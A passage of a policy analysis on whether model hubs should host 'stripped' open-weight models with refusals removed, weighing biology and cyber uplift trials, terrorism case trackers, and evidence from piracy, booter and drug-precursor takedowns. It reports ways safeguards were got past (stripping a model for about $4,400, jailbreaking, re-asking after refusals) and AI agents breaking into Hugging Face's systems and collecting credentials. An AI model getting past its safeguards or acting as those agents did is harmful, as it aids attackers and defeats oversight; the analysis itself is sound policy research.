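This does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favorable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% managed to keep a cell culture alive and growing, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21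 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success less likely with AI) to 2.62.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and a novice was unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to move your hands. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to find it less helpful, while the people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

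The researchers used versions of the models without safety classifiers, the separate programs that companies use to block dangerous exchanges. The trial therefore measured what capable AI with few safeguards adds beyond internet access. It had no group using more heavily guarded models, so it can't show how much difference safeguards make.

The trial's participants used the best closed models of mid-2025, and open-weight models have since caught up. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, after the trial had ended. Someone who could run a stripped copy of GLM-5.2 would therefore probably have an assistant at least as capable as the participants had. This comparison doesn't apply to the small models that run on a laptop, which are the ones most novices would use.

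### Novices at a computer

A trial of work done entirely on a computer found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They usually did one task each, either with AI or with the internet alone.

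AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, about three and a half times as high. The abstract's claim that they were 4.16 times more accurate uses an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for every wrong one. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, those without it 5.1%, and experts using the internet 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores.

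On most of the tests, though, the best model did better alone than the novices did with AI. The novices ignored good advice or mixed it with bad advice, so a more skilled user could probably have got more help from the same models.

The participants with AI used models with safeguards, and 89.6% of them gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. The abstract's claim that they reported little difficulty is stronger, because the 89.6% could include people who never mentioned safeguards. If refusals hardly hindered anyone, removing them would have made little difference in this trial. But the participants were answering test questions and had no reason to mention a violent purpose. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models complied far less often when the user admitted wanting to cause harm, so an openly malicious novice would probably have met more refusals.

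Zhang and colleagues also noted that a refusal may be a weak defence even when it works, because users can see that they have hit a safeguard and determined ones then try another route. They thought a plausible but wrong answer could deter people better by wasting their time. Since determined users try other routes anyway, the absence of refusals probably matters most for people who are not very determined.

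Anthropic had earlier run smaller trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, in which novices worked on how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that access to the model notably helped the novices, and that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants, so one or two unusually able people could have changed the result.

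### Why the trials disagree

Written tests and laboratory work present a novice with different obstacles. On a written test, the novice can paste the problem into a chatbot and submit the answer. Experts wrote the problem in the right technical terms, so the novice doesn't have to know what to ask. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and then carry out the advice by hand.

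The results also depend on how researchers score success. Hong and colleagues' main measure required a participant to complete three hard tasks, so people who completed only two counted as failures. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer. Their scoring would clearly show a modest improvement at every stage, which Hong and colleagues' measure might miss.

The computer trial is probably the better guide to harms that consist of text or code, but it will exaggerate the effect for harms that require making a physical object. Even the trial by Hong and colleagues was easier than a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the stages into one process.

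Neither trial compared a stripped model with its original. That comparison would need a third group, so that one group has only the internet, one also has the original model, and one also has a stripped copy of it. The difference in results between the last two groups would show what removing refusals adds. To measure what a hub adds, researchers could tell some participants to find their own model and block the hub for half of them. The task would have to be harmless but of a kind that models usually refuse, which is difficult to arrange.

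### "It's all on the internet anyway"

A common objection is that a search engine gives people the same information as these models, and one result in Zhang and colleagues' trial partly supports it. On a long virology task, novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this turned a research problem into a reading exercise. Refusals and a missing section of the instructions also affected this test, so the result is shaky. If the researchers are right, much of a model's help to a novice is in finding the right source among thousands, because public information is no use to a person who can't find or recognise it.

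Tech Against Terrorism ran a pilot to test whether models give more help than web searches. For each harmful request, software ran the equivalent searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Tech Against Terrorism then graded how far the model's answer went beyond those results. For weapons, it also considered whether the answer was accurate, since inaccurate instructions wouldn't help. Around a third of the answers gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what ordinary searching would have found. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than public sources, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

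The comparison is good, but its results need careful interpretation. No one tried to act on the answers, and a single bad answer was enough to put a model among the 15. The baseline could also be too high or too low. A real novice would probably find less than a competent searcher, which would make the models' advantage larger, but someone who spent weeks searching might find more.

Only two of the 27 models were stripped, so at least 13 of the 15 models, and at least seven of the nine, still had their safeguards. This is fairly strong evidence that models add something beyond what a search engine offers. It also confirms that people can get dangerous answers without a stripped model.

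### Cyberattacks

Much of the evidence on hacking comes from tests of models working alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by comparing the release dates of models with similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

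The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those for a technical person with little security knowledge to those for experts, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. A run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. The network had no defenders, so either model might do worse against a real company.

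AISI made these estimates before GLM-5.3 came out. CAISI later placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the web-hosting company Donweb.

Closed models could already do the same things a few months earlier, which limits how much a stripped model can add to the hacking ability already available. But nobody monitors how people use the stripped model. AISI also met very few refusals. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but the testers got past that by asking again, so a stripped copy would have saved them only a few repeated requests.

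People disagree about whether novices or skilled attackers gain more. In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, day and night with hardly any human involvement. If so, a novice could soon do what used to take an expert. But jyn offers this as an opinion, without measurements of what novices achieve.

The documented successes mostly involve experts. Donweb reports that an expert working with Anthropic spent less than an hour of attention over one day while GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. The research group Epoch AI did something similar with Firefox. An attacker would still have had to put such a page online and get people to visit it. A model can save an expert days of work on the hardest step, but a novice may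 need help with the other steps too.

The largest models also suit skilled attackers better than novices because they need powerful hardware. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that running GLM-5.2 privately takes a server with eight data-centre processors. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to such servers, as they already sell malware. Novices could then buy access, but the sellers wouldn't need a hub to get a stripped model. Anthropic's team stripped GLM-5.3 on its first attempt, using about 2,200 processor-hours ($4,400), according to Donweb, and several developers published stripped versions within days of the model's release.

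Criminals seem interested in the GLM models. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Jailbreaking targets the original model, so it doesn't require a stripped copy.

### A warning and a quiet month

Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September 2026. They warned that the model's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", but added that defenders could also benefit. In the tests, according to Donweb, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on known Chrome flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for the restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

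A week later Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more attacks than before but no sudden jump in risk. Donweb restated his point about the evidence more strongly, saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

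Critical security flaws in widely used software were then announced in a rush that people in the industry called "Black October", followed by a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert (2026) revisited the argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert largely stood by it but admitted being nervous about it and not being a security expert, and thought "fine" might have been the wrong word for the expensive work now facing software companies. Lambert doesn't trace any of October's events to GLM-5.3. Finding many flaws can also be a sign of defenders at work, since they must find a flaw before they can fix it.

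Anthropic and Lambert disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic was describing what attackers could do and Lambert what they had visibly done. A month is a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out and discovered.

Lambert has argued that closed models lie behind most documented attacks that used AI, according to Donweb. That may be true, but the public record is biased toward closed models, because the companies that run them can read users' conversations and publish reports about the criminals among them. Nobody can do this for a model on a private server. An attack planned with a stripped model may also look exactly like one planned without AI, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are few. Still, a very large wave of novice attacks would have been hard to miss, and by the end of October nobody had shown that one had happened.

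### Plots and attacks

The record for violence has the same bias. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's tracker listed more than 30 cases in which someone used AI for practical help with a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The death toll doesn't measure what AI added, because some of the attackers would surely have gone ahead without it.

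The totals don't separate stripped models from ordinary chatbots, so they don't show how many of the plotters relied on a model without refusals. The known details of individual cases point mostly to ordinary chatbots. NPR described people using popular ones to plan mass violence, while the clearest sign of a stripped model in a bomb plot is one person's boast in a pro-ISIS chat room. But stripped models may be undercounted, because investigators can get chat records from a company but may never find out what someone typed into a model on a laptop. Court cases also come months or years after the events, so the tracker mostly reflects the period before stripped models became so common.

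The cases show that refusals on mainstream chatbots fail to stop some people. An ordinary chatbot was good enough for these people, so removing stripped models from a hub would not have stopped them. The tracker can't include people who gave up after a refusal, who are the people a hosted copy would have helped.

Sceptics point out that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple tools that they can easily adapt, and doubt that AI will transform what they do. Tech Against Terrorism largely agrees, but replies that a stripped model on a private computer is such a tool, with no account for a company to close. The group doesn't distinguish, though, between stripped models that are cheap and simple to run and the much more capable ones near the frontier, which need an expensive server. For now, a lone attacker has to choose between the two.

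### Encouragement

A model might also make a person more likely to act, even if it teaches them nothing. Tech Against Terrorism considers this more worrying than any single dangerous fact. Over a long series of conversations, a model, unlike a search engine, could help someone justify their choice of target, talk them out of a doubt, or treat the plan as a serious project. Each reply might look harmless on its own.

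There is very little direct evidence on how much a refusal-free model helps a novice do harm. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot used single questions, so it did not test long conversations. Researchers can't ethically give a model to people drifting towards violence and observe what they do.

It seems plausible from the biology trials that AI would get more people to begin a violent plan, and that many of them would then fail. In the laboratory, people with AI were more likely to start tasks but no more likely to finish the core set. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, AI made novices sound much more confident, but when they said they were 100% sure, they scored only about 45%. Novices without AI scored about 35% when they were equally sure, so AI did not make novices worse judges of their own answers. This evidence is indirect, because growing cells in a paid study is very different from deciding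 to kill someone.

It is even less clear that stripping makes a model more encouraging. Ordinary chatbots can also be too agreeable, and one may flatter a user for hours without receiving a request it was trained to refuse. Stripping could still matter because it removes most refusals, which interrupt the conversation and may include a suggestion to seek help. A stripped model may also sound more certain. Fafuła's two stripped models used fewer words expressing doubt than their originals, though the task was predicting share prices.

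Running a model privately also removes the chance that a company will notice a disturbing conversation and act on it. This is equally true of original and stripped models, so the loss comes from publishing the weights.

Researchers could learn more without involving anyone at risk by simulating a user who becomes more extreme over many conversations. They could then compare how often the original model and its stripped copy raise objections, suggest seeking help or go along with the user's plan. This would show whether stripping changes the model's behaviour, but not how that behaviour affects people.

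### Which harms depend most on hosting

Hosting probably matters most when the text itself is harmful, a small model can write it, and the original releases usually refuse to. Examples include abusive sexual role-play, explicit threats and violent propaganda. The user needs no laboratory or expensive computer, and is often someone who would never have stripped a model. If stripped models encourage lone attackers more than ordinary ones do, hosting probably matters there too, because a private conversation needs only a modest machine.

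A stripped model helps a novice with fraud less than one might expect, because a scam message often resembles an ordinary business email, and the original model will write one for a user who hides the purpose. The same is true of planning an attack, since original models already answer most requests about it. A stripped model adds more on explosives, which original models usually refuse to discuss, but the user still has to get a correct answer and then build something from it.

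Hosting stripped models probably matters least for advanced hacking with the largest models. The people best placed to do such hacking have servers, can strip a model for a few thousand dollars, and often meet no refusals anyway. This could change quickly if smaller models become able to carry out whole attacks for people who don't understand how the attacks work. Novices would then gain the most, and many of them would get their model from a hub.

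Hosting also seems to have fairly little effect on the risk from biological weapons at present, because most novices lack the laboratory skill, whatever model they use. But so many people could die that even a small effect could matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 100. If Hong and colleagues' 1.4-fold estimate applied to the whole project, AI would add 40 expected deaths, and if a tenth of that depended on hosting, hosting would account for 4. At the top of their range, it would account for about 16, but their results are also compatible with no effect. Their trial of 153 people was too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

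## What does removing stripped models from a hub prevent, and what does it cost?

Some stripped models have already disappeared from Hugging Face, but nobody has tried removing all of them. The effects of a small removal don't reliably predict those of a large one, so the best evidence on large removals comes from other fields, such as film piracy.

### Removals so far

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The takedown limited how the uploader could advertise models but hardly reduced what they could supply. In November Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had several models on the site, including another stripped GLM-5.3 and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Visitors had to accept conditions before downloading the remaining GLM-5.3, but anyone who did could probably use it for the same things as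 the deleted one.

Limiting advertisements may still be worthwhile, because someone browsing for an attack tool might pass over a model with a vaguer name. But Hugging Face left other people's advertisements in place. One was for a GLM-5.3 derivative, which its creators described as built for offensive cybersecurity. They said it had produced working ransomware in tests.

A larger loss came some time after early March 2026, when the account with 936 repackaged copies, 11% of all those in the study, disappeared. 10a Labs does not report whether the company or the account's owner removed it. According to 10a Labs, copies of the models still exist elsewhere. That is likely, since the account only repackaged models that other people had stripped, but 10a Labs did not count how many of the 936 had another copy that a home computer could run. That number matters because 10a Labs also argues that,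 in practical terms, a stripped model is not available to application developers at scale unless someone has compressed and copied it. By that reasoning, deleting the only compressed copy of a model would reduce developers' access to it.

10a Labs concludes that removing the original stripped models "does not meaningfully reduce availability". This is convincing for popular models, which have many copies. An obscure model may have no copies, in which case deleting the original makes it unavailable, though few people will want it.

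The conclusion also applies only to the people who strip models. They are numerous, and the 22 most productive made 31% of the originals. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. One of those three is the account that vanished, and the other two made about 45% of the remaining copies. 10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply, where action against a few accounts would affect more of what people can easily use.

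But the figures show only who does the repackaging now, not how hard they would be to replace. Compressing a model is routine work. If a hub closed the largest repackager's account, other volunteers could take over, or the same people could return under a new name. However, users have opened roughly 3,000 discussions on that account's request system, which suggests that many of them would rather ask than do the work themselves. Closing whole accounts would also remove many ordinary models. One of the two remaining repackagers would lose more than 25,000 of them along with 364 stripped ones.

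Hugging Face could use the 936 missing copies to check whether losing stripped models reduces their use. After the account vanished, users may have switched to other copies of the same models, which would show up as a rise in downloads of those copies, or someone may have soon remade the missing ones. If neither happened, the loss probably reduced use.

### Supplies outside the hub

Some people are preparing for bigger removals. In *LibreAGI* (2026), 박정환 describes a members-only archive that distributes open-weight models by BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another's computers. On 30 November 2026 its catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of them stripped models. Members earn credit for keeping copies available, at four times the normal rate when only one copy is left.

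So far the archive adds almost nothing to the supply of stripped models. All 30 repositories that its entries came from were still on Hugging Face the next day, and anyone could download them without accepting conditions. It also accepts only files that match a public Hugging Face repository, so after a hub-wide removal it would have to change its rules to add new stripped models. It serves more as a backup for models that already exist. If the archive closes, another site could rebuild the network from its public catalogue.

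Stripping tools are also hard to suppress. Other programmers kept developing one of the leading tools after its original repository was closed to further changes in November 2026.

These alternatives suit people who know what they are looking for. A beginner who found a stripped model through Hugging Face's search box is unlikely to apply to join a file-sharing archive. The crucial unknown is how many such people would give up if a hub removed all its stripped models. No study has measured the use of stripped models before and after such a removal.

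### Blocking one piracy site or many

Film piracy is the closest comparison, because pirated films are also digital files available from many sites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) covers three rounds of court-ordered blocking in the United Kingdom. Internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site, in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013, and 53 more in 2014. Each time, the films stayed online but became harder to reach.

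The researchers had records of which websites a large panel of people visited. The blocks applied to everyone in the country, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so they compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them. If the blocks changed behaviour, the frequent users should have changed the most.

After the 2012 block, the heavy users moved to other piracy sites and to VPNs, which make a person appear to be in another country. The block did not increase their use of legal sites. The 2014 blocks reduced piracy among the affected users and increased their visits to paid legal sites by 7% to 12%. Some people who had not visited a paid site in the previous three months also seem to have subscribed.

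The 2013 blocks raised legal use by a similar amount, but the evidence is weaker. The data covered only ten groups of users, not individuals, and on the strictest test the rise could more easily have been chance. VPN use rose as well, and visits to other BitTorrent sites did not fall.

Danaher and colleagues explain the contrast by the effort of switching. Most users of one blocked site already know another, but when dozens of sites go at once, people have to find an unfamiliar one, learn to use it and decide whether it is safe. At that point a legal subscription starts to look easier. (The researchers also thought that a large round of blocking might frighten some people by suggesting stricter enforcement.)

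The film industry's trade association says in its summary *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016) that visits to the 53 blocked sites fell by 90% and visits to unblocked ones did not rise. The industry benefits from such findings and has supplied data for some of this group's work. But Danaher says in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the researchers are guaranteed the right to publish whatever they find.

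The most useful finding for model hubs is the difference between one site and many. The 2012 result suggests that if Hugging Face alone removed stripped models, many users would go to Ollama or another host. If all the large hosts removed them, some users would probably stop looking, even though the files still existed somewhere. Some real evidence therefore supports the invented example of two similar hosts that could each prevent little alone.

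A hub stores the files, so it can also delete them, which is a stronger measure than blocking access. Danaher and colleagues point to Megaupload, a storage site that held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, and Kino.to, a German site that only linked to films stored elsewhere. Sales of the biggest films rose after the authorities shut Megaupload. After they shut Kino.to, new linking sites replaced it and piracy did not fall. Hugging Face stores files, as Megaupload did, and helps people find them, as Kino.to did. But replacing Megaupload's collection would have been slow and expensive, whereas anyone with a copy of a small stripped model can upload it again the same day.

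The comparison with piracy also fails because film viewers come back every week for something new, so an obstacle can discourage them many times, while a person who wants a stripped model has to succeed only once. Removing a model from a hub doesn't affect the copies already on people's computers. Some people return for stripped versions of newly released models, so removal is more effective for future models than for old ones.

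Pirates also had a good substitute in Netflix. Someone who wants a story slightly too violent for an ordinary chatbot may do just as well by rewording the request. But a person looking for bomb instructions may have no legal alternative, which gives them more reason to keep searching. An average across ordinary film viewers is therefore weak evidence about the most determined few.

### Takedowns of paid attack services

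*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, comes closer to measuring harm than Danaher and colleagues' study of viewing habits. It examined police action against booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working, and a month of attacks typically costs $10 to $20.

The researchers recorded a large share of the attacks using decoy computers that attackers mistook for machines they could exploit. Collier and colleagues then modelled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and seasonal patterns such as school holidays, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level.

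The table shows three of the falls they found. The last column multiplies each fall's size by its length to give the equivalent number of days of normal activity lost.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Length | Days of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police take down one large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | About 4 |
| A forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | About 27 |
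| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | About 22 |

Closing the forum section had about six times the effect of taking down a single large service, measured in days of normal activity. Measured in number of attacks, the effect was roughly three times as large, because weekly attacks had about doubled between the two events. The closure is the most relevant case for a hub because the forum, HackForums, was where sellers advertised and customers found them, and it did not carry out attacks itself. Its owner closed the section after a telephone call with an FBI agent. The booters could still operate, yet attacks fell for about three months. A replacement forum eventually attracted almost 800 members, so some of the trade moved.

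Police had also arrested the alleged operators of a major booter seven weeks before the forum closed, and an enormous attack had disrupted Twitter and Netflix one week before. Some customers may have stopped because they were afraid of the police. Collier and colleagues had no comparison group that could separate the effect of the closure from the effects of these other events.

Displacement was clearest after the FBI closed two of the three largest booters in December 2018. The third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market. In March 2019, one of the closed services came back under a similar name and attacks started to grow again. Another team studied the same action using network traffic data and found a smaller fall in attacks.

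Later takedowns were bigger. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a continuing global operation against booters, using web traffic, visits to seized sites, millions of attack records and messages from underground forums. In *Taking Down Booters*, a summary of that work, the researchers argue that police do not need to destroy the market. If booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals, they write, "that alone would be a win". This is a sensible standard for stripped models too, and removing them from a hub could meet it even if determined criminals still had them.

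But the booter evidence fits companies that sell access to stripped models better than it fits hubs. Buying an attack is illegal in most countries, so booter customers had reason to fear a takedown, while downloading a stripped model is generally legal. Seizing a booter's server also cuts off every customer at once, whereas a downloaded model keeps working after the hub takes down its copy.

Even with arrests, the effects lasted only weeks or months. If a hub deleted its stripped models once and then stopped checking, most of them would probably come back.

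### Restricting drug ingredients

Illegal drugs provide a third comparison, in which a few suppliers mattered a great deal. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied what happened in 1995 after the US government shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the precursor chemicals for the country's methamphetamine.

The price of the drug tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions were almost back to their earlier levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime, even while people were using less of the drug. So a restriction can reduce use a lot without reducing every harm that people associate with it.

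Like the two chemical companies, the three accounts that make half of the repackaged models provide a large share of the supply. But buyers use up chemicals and have to buy more, whereas a single surviving copy of a model can supply everyone who finds it. Removing the largest repackagers would mainly reduce the supply of convenient copies of new models. Even that effect might fade faster than the methamphetamine shortage did, because a new repackager needs a computer rather than a chemical factory.

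None of these studies estimates p without hosting, the chance that someone would still get a refusal-free model after a removal. They suggest that acting against many sources at once works much better than acting against one, and that the effect usually fades unless someone maintains it.

### Milder steps

Instead of deleting stripped models, a hub could gate access to them, leave them out of its search results or restrict repackaged copies. Nobody seems to have tested these steps on stripped models, so their likely effects are a matter of judgement.

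An access gate requires visitors to take a step, such as accepting conditions or proving their identity, before they can download a model. Accepting conditions takes a few seconds and will stop hardly anyone who means harm. An identity check would be a more serious obstacle because it would deter people who are afraid of being traced, but it would also deter honest people who value their privacy. Anyone who has passed through a gate can publish a compressed copy without one, so the hub would have to gate every copy too. Hugging Face's links between models and their parents would help it find these copies, but only when uploaders had filled them in.

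Hiding stripped models from search would mainly affect people who come across them by accident or have only a vague idea of what they want. A security researcher who already had a model's address could still use the model. The piracy evidence gives some reason to expect hiding to work, since the effort of finding a new site seems to have discouraged people. But Google and forum posts could still lead people to the models, and the hub would also have to hide them from its model family trees.

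A hub could also show a warning to people who search for stripped models. The UK's National Crime Agency tried something similar with booters. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets, which had been rising, stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose slightly faster than before. The comparison with the United States makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count alone. A hub's warning would have less force because the download is legal, whereas the adverts could truthfully warn people that they risked prosecution. The hub's warning could still include a crisis line for someone in distress.

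Restricting repackaged copies would affect beginners most. A hub could refuse to host compressed versions of stripped models, or remove the button that opens them in a desktop chat program. Skilled users could compress a model themselves, which many beginners could not do, though some beginners would manage with a small uncompressed model. 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored repositories involved models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the sizes easiest to run on laptops and home graphics cards. This restriction would achieve little by itself as long as Ollama offered stripped models ready to run.

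The invented example used earlier, which had 10 expected harms with hosting, gives a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose all the large hosts took these milder steps, and the chance of getting a refusal-free model fell from 0.90 to 0.80 for middling users and from 0.50 to 0.25 for casual ones, with no change for skilled users. Expected harms would fall to 9.25. On these figures, the milder steps would prevent 0.75 harms, which is more than double the 0.3 that one hub would prevent by removing everything alone, but much less than the 2 that full removal by every large hub would prevent.

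Each of these steps requires the hub to know which models are stripped. Labels are the easiest clue to check, but they are unreliable. Judging by the false matches in 10a Labs' search, automatically deleting models by keyword would wrongly remove thousands of uploads. Uploaders would also have a reason to leave labels out once labels had consequences. The hub could then check a model's parent and training data, as Lin and colleagues did, or test models itself, which would take more work.

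### Security work

Security testing is the strongest case for keeping stripped models available. Professionals who test a client's system have to do many of the things an attacker does, and a model that refuses to write attack code may be useless to them. Woodward, who criticises Hugging Face for hosting these models, accepts that they are effective defensive tools for investigating security flaws, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Weidmann says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, which may be right, but nobody has published figures on it. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks and points out that uploaders lose control of a model once they release it.

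People often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face itself, in which AI agents broke into part of the company's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset let the agents run code on one of its machines, and over a weekend they collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems. The company did not know at first which model the agents ran on. *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reported that the agents were OpenAI's.

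Hugging Face's staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to running GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days, and did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

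This is a good argument for open-weight models, but GLM-5.2 was an original release with its refusals in place, so the analysis would have gone just as well if Hugging Face had deleted every stripped model the week before. The company also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, though it advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

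SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) repeats a developer's claim that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security flaws for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to help. This story has the same limitation as the previous one, since nothing suggests that the developer used a stripped copy.

The more firmly a model refuses requests, the more both defenders and attackers need a stripped copy. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, the original release of GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits, so stripping it would not have made it more willing to do that work for defenders. If developers strengthen their models' refusals, both groups will need stripped copies more.

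There are other ways to meet that need. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Such schemes work well for large, established organisations, but independent researchers may never get access. Arditi suggests letting users adapt a model without removing all its safeguards, as a middle course between models that only their developers control and models with almost no limits. Hadetskyi and colleagues tried to build a model of this kind, which would help with hacking but refuse other harmful requests. Hosting such models would serve security testers but not people who want help with explosives.

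### Research and visibility

Much of the evidence about stripped models comes from copies on Hugging Face. Without them, researchers could still strip their own models for many experiments, but these might be unrepresentative. The hosted copies that Young tested, for example, refused far less often than the ones Young made. Researchers who could study only their own copies might therefore overestimate how often the stripped models people use refuse. They would also miss the faults that uploaders introduce by accident, such as the outdated template that Fafuła found.

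A hub also makes the supply visible. Its labels, family trees and upload dates let 10a Labs notice the surge in production after Heretic appeared. Outsiders can see which models the members-only archive lists but not how many copies exist, and the site says it doesn't store the addresses of the people sharing them. If stripped models moved to places like that, it would be harder to notice a dangerous new one spreading.

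This is a real loss, but it is easy to exaggerate. Seeing that a model exists doesn't reveal who is using it or for what. Hugging Face has better information in its download records, but nobody outside the company can say whether it has used them to stop any harm. After removing a model, a hub could keep much of the benefit by preserving the model's description and dates and giving approved researchers access to the files.

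### If criminals can replace a model, so can everyone else

If a deleted model is easy to replace, its removal takes little from criminals or from honest users such as security testers and novelists. If it is hard to replace, honest users lose a lot, but so do many of the people who would have done harm. Opponents of removal sometimes say both that anyone can replace a deleted model and that deleting models would badly hurt honest users, but these claims undermine each other.

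The formula for marginal harm has a counterpart for benefits:

benefit lost through removal = N × (p with hosting − p without hosting) × b

Here N is the number of honest users in a group, and b is how much more useful a refusal-free model is to each of them than their next-best alternative. The middle term is the same as before. If an honest user and a malicious one have the same skills and know the same websites, removal reduces their chances of getting a model by the same amount.

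Removal makes little difference to skilled attackers or defenders. A security company with its own servers can strip a model, as Cracken AI did, and so can a criminal group with similar resources. Hugging Face could certainly have done so in July if GLM-5.2 had refused. Smaller organisations are in a harder position. One reader of Hugging Face's account asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be good enough for people without expensive hardware. After removal, a small charity under attack would have as much trouble as a novice criminal making or finding a stripped copy of such a model, and much less time to do it.

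Removal would therefore mostly affect beginners, both honest and malicious. The honest ones probably far outnumber the malicious ones, and many want adult fiction, role-play or frank answers about drugs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that removal by all the large hubs left 20,000 honest beginners without a stripped model, and that each would have paid $20 to keep one. They would lose $400,000 worth of enjoyment or convenience. If the removal prevented 2 serious harms, as in the earlier example, it would be worthwhile if the average harm did more than $200,000 of damage. A killing does far more damage than that and most frauds do less, so whether removal is worthwhile depends on which harms stripped models contribute to.

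Removal hurts honest users more than malicious ones in one respect, because honest users are more likely to obey rules. A hospital's security team may be allowed to download models from Hugging Face but not from an anonymous file-sharing archive, a restriction that wouldn't stop a criminal. Someone determined to do harm may also search longer for a removed model than someone who is merely curious.

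Honest users can usually say who they are. A tester can show a contract with a client and a researcher can name a university, but a would-be bomber has good reason to avoid questions. A hub could therefore remove stripped models from public view and give them only to people who pass a check. That would reduce access much more for malicious beginners than for honest professionals. The hub would have to pay people to run the checks, and hobbyists with no institution behind them would mostly lose access.

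## Is a hub responsible if others would supply the same model?

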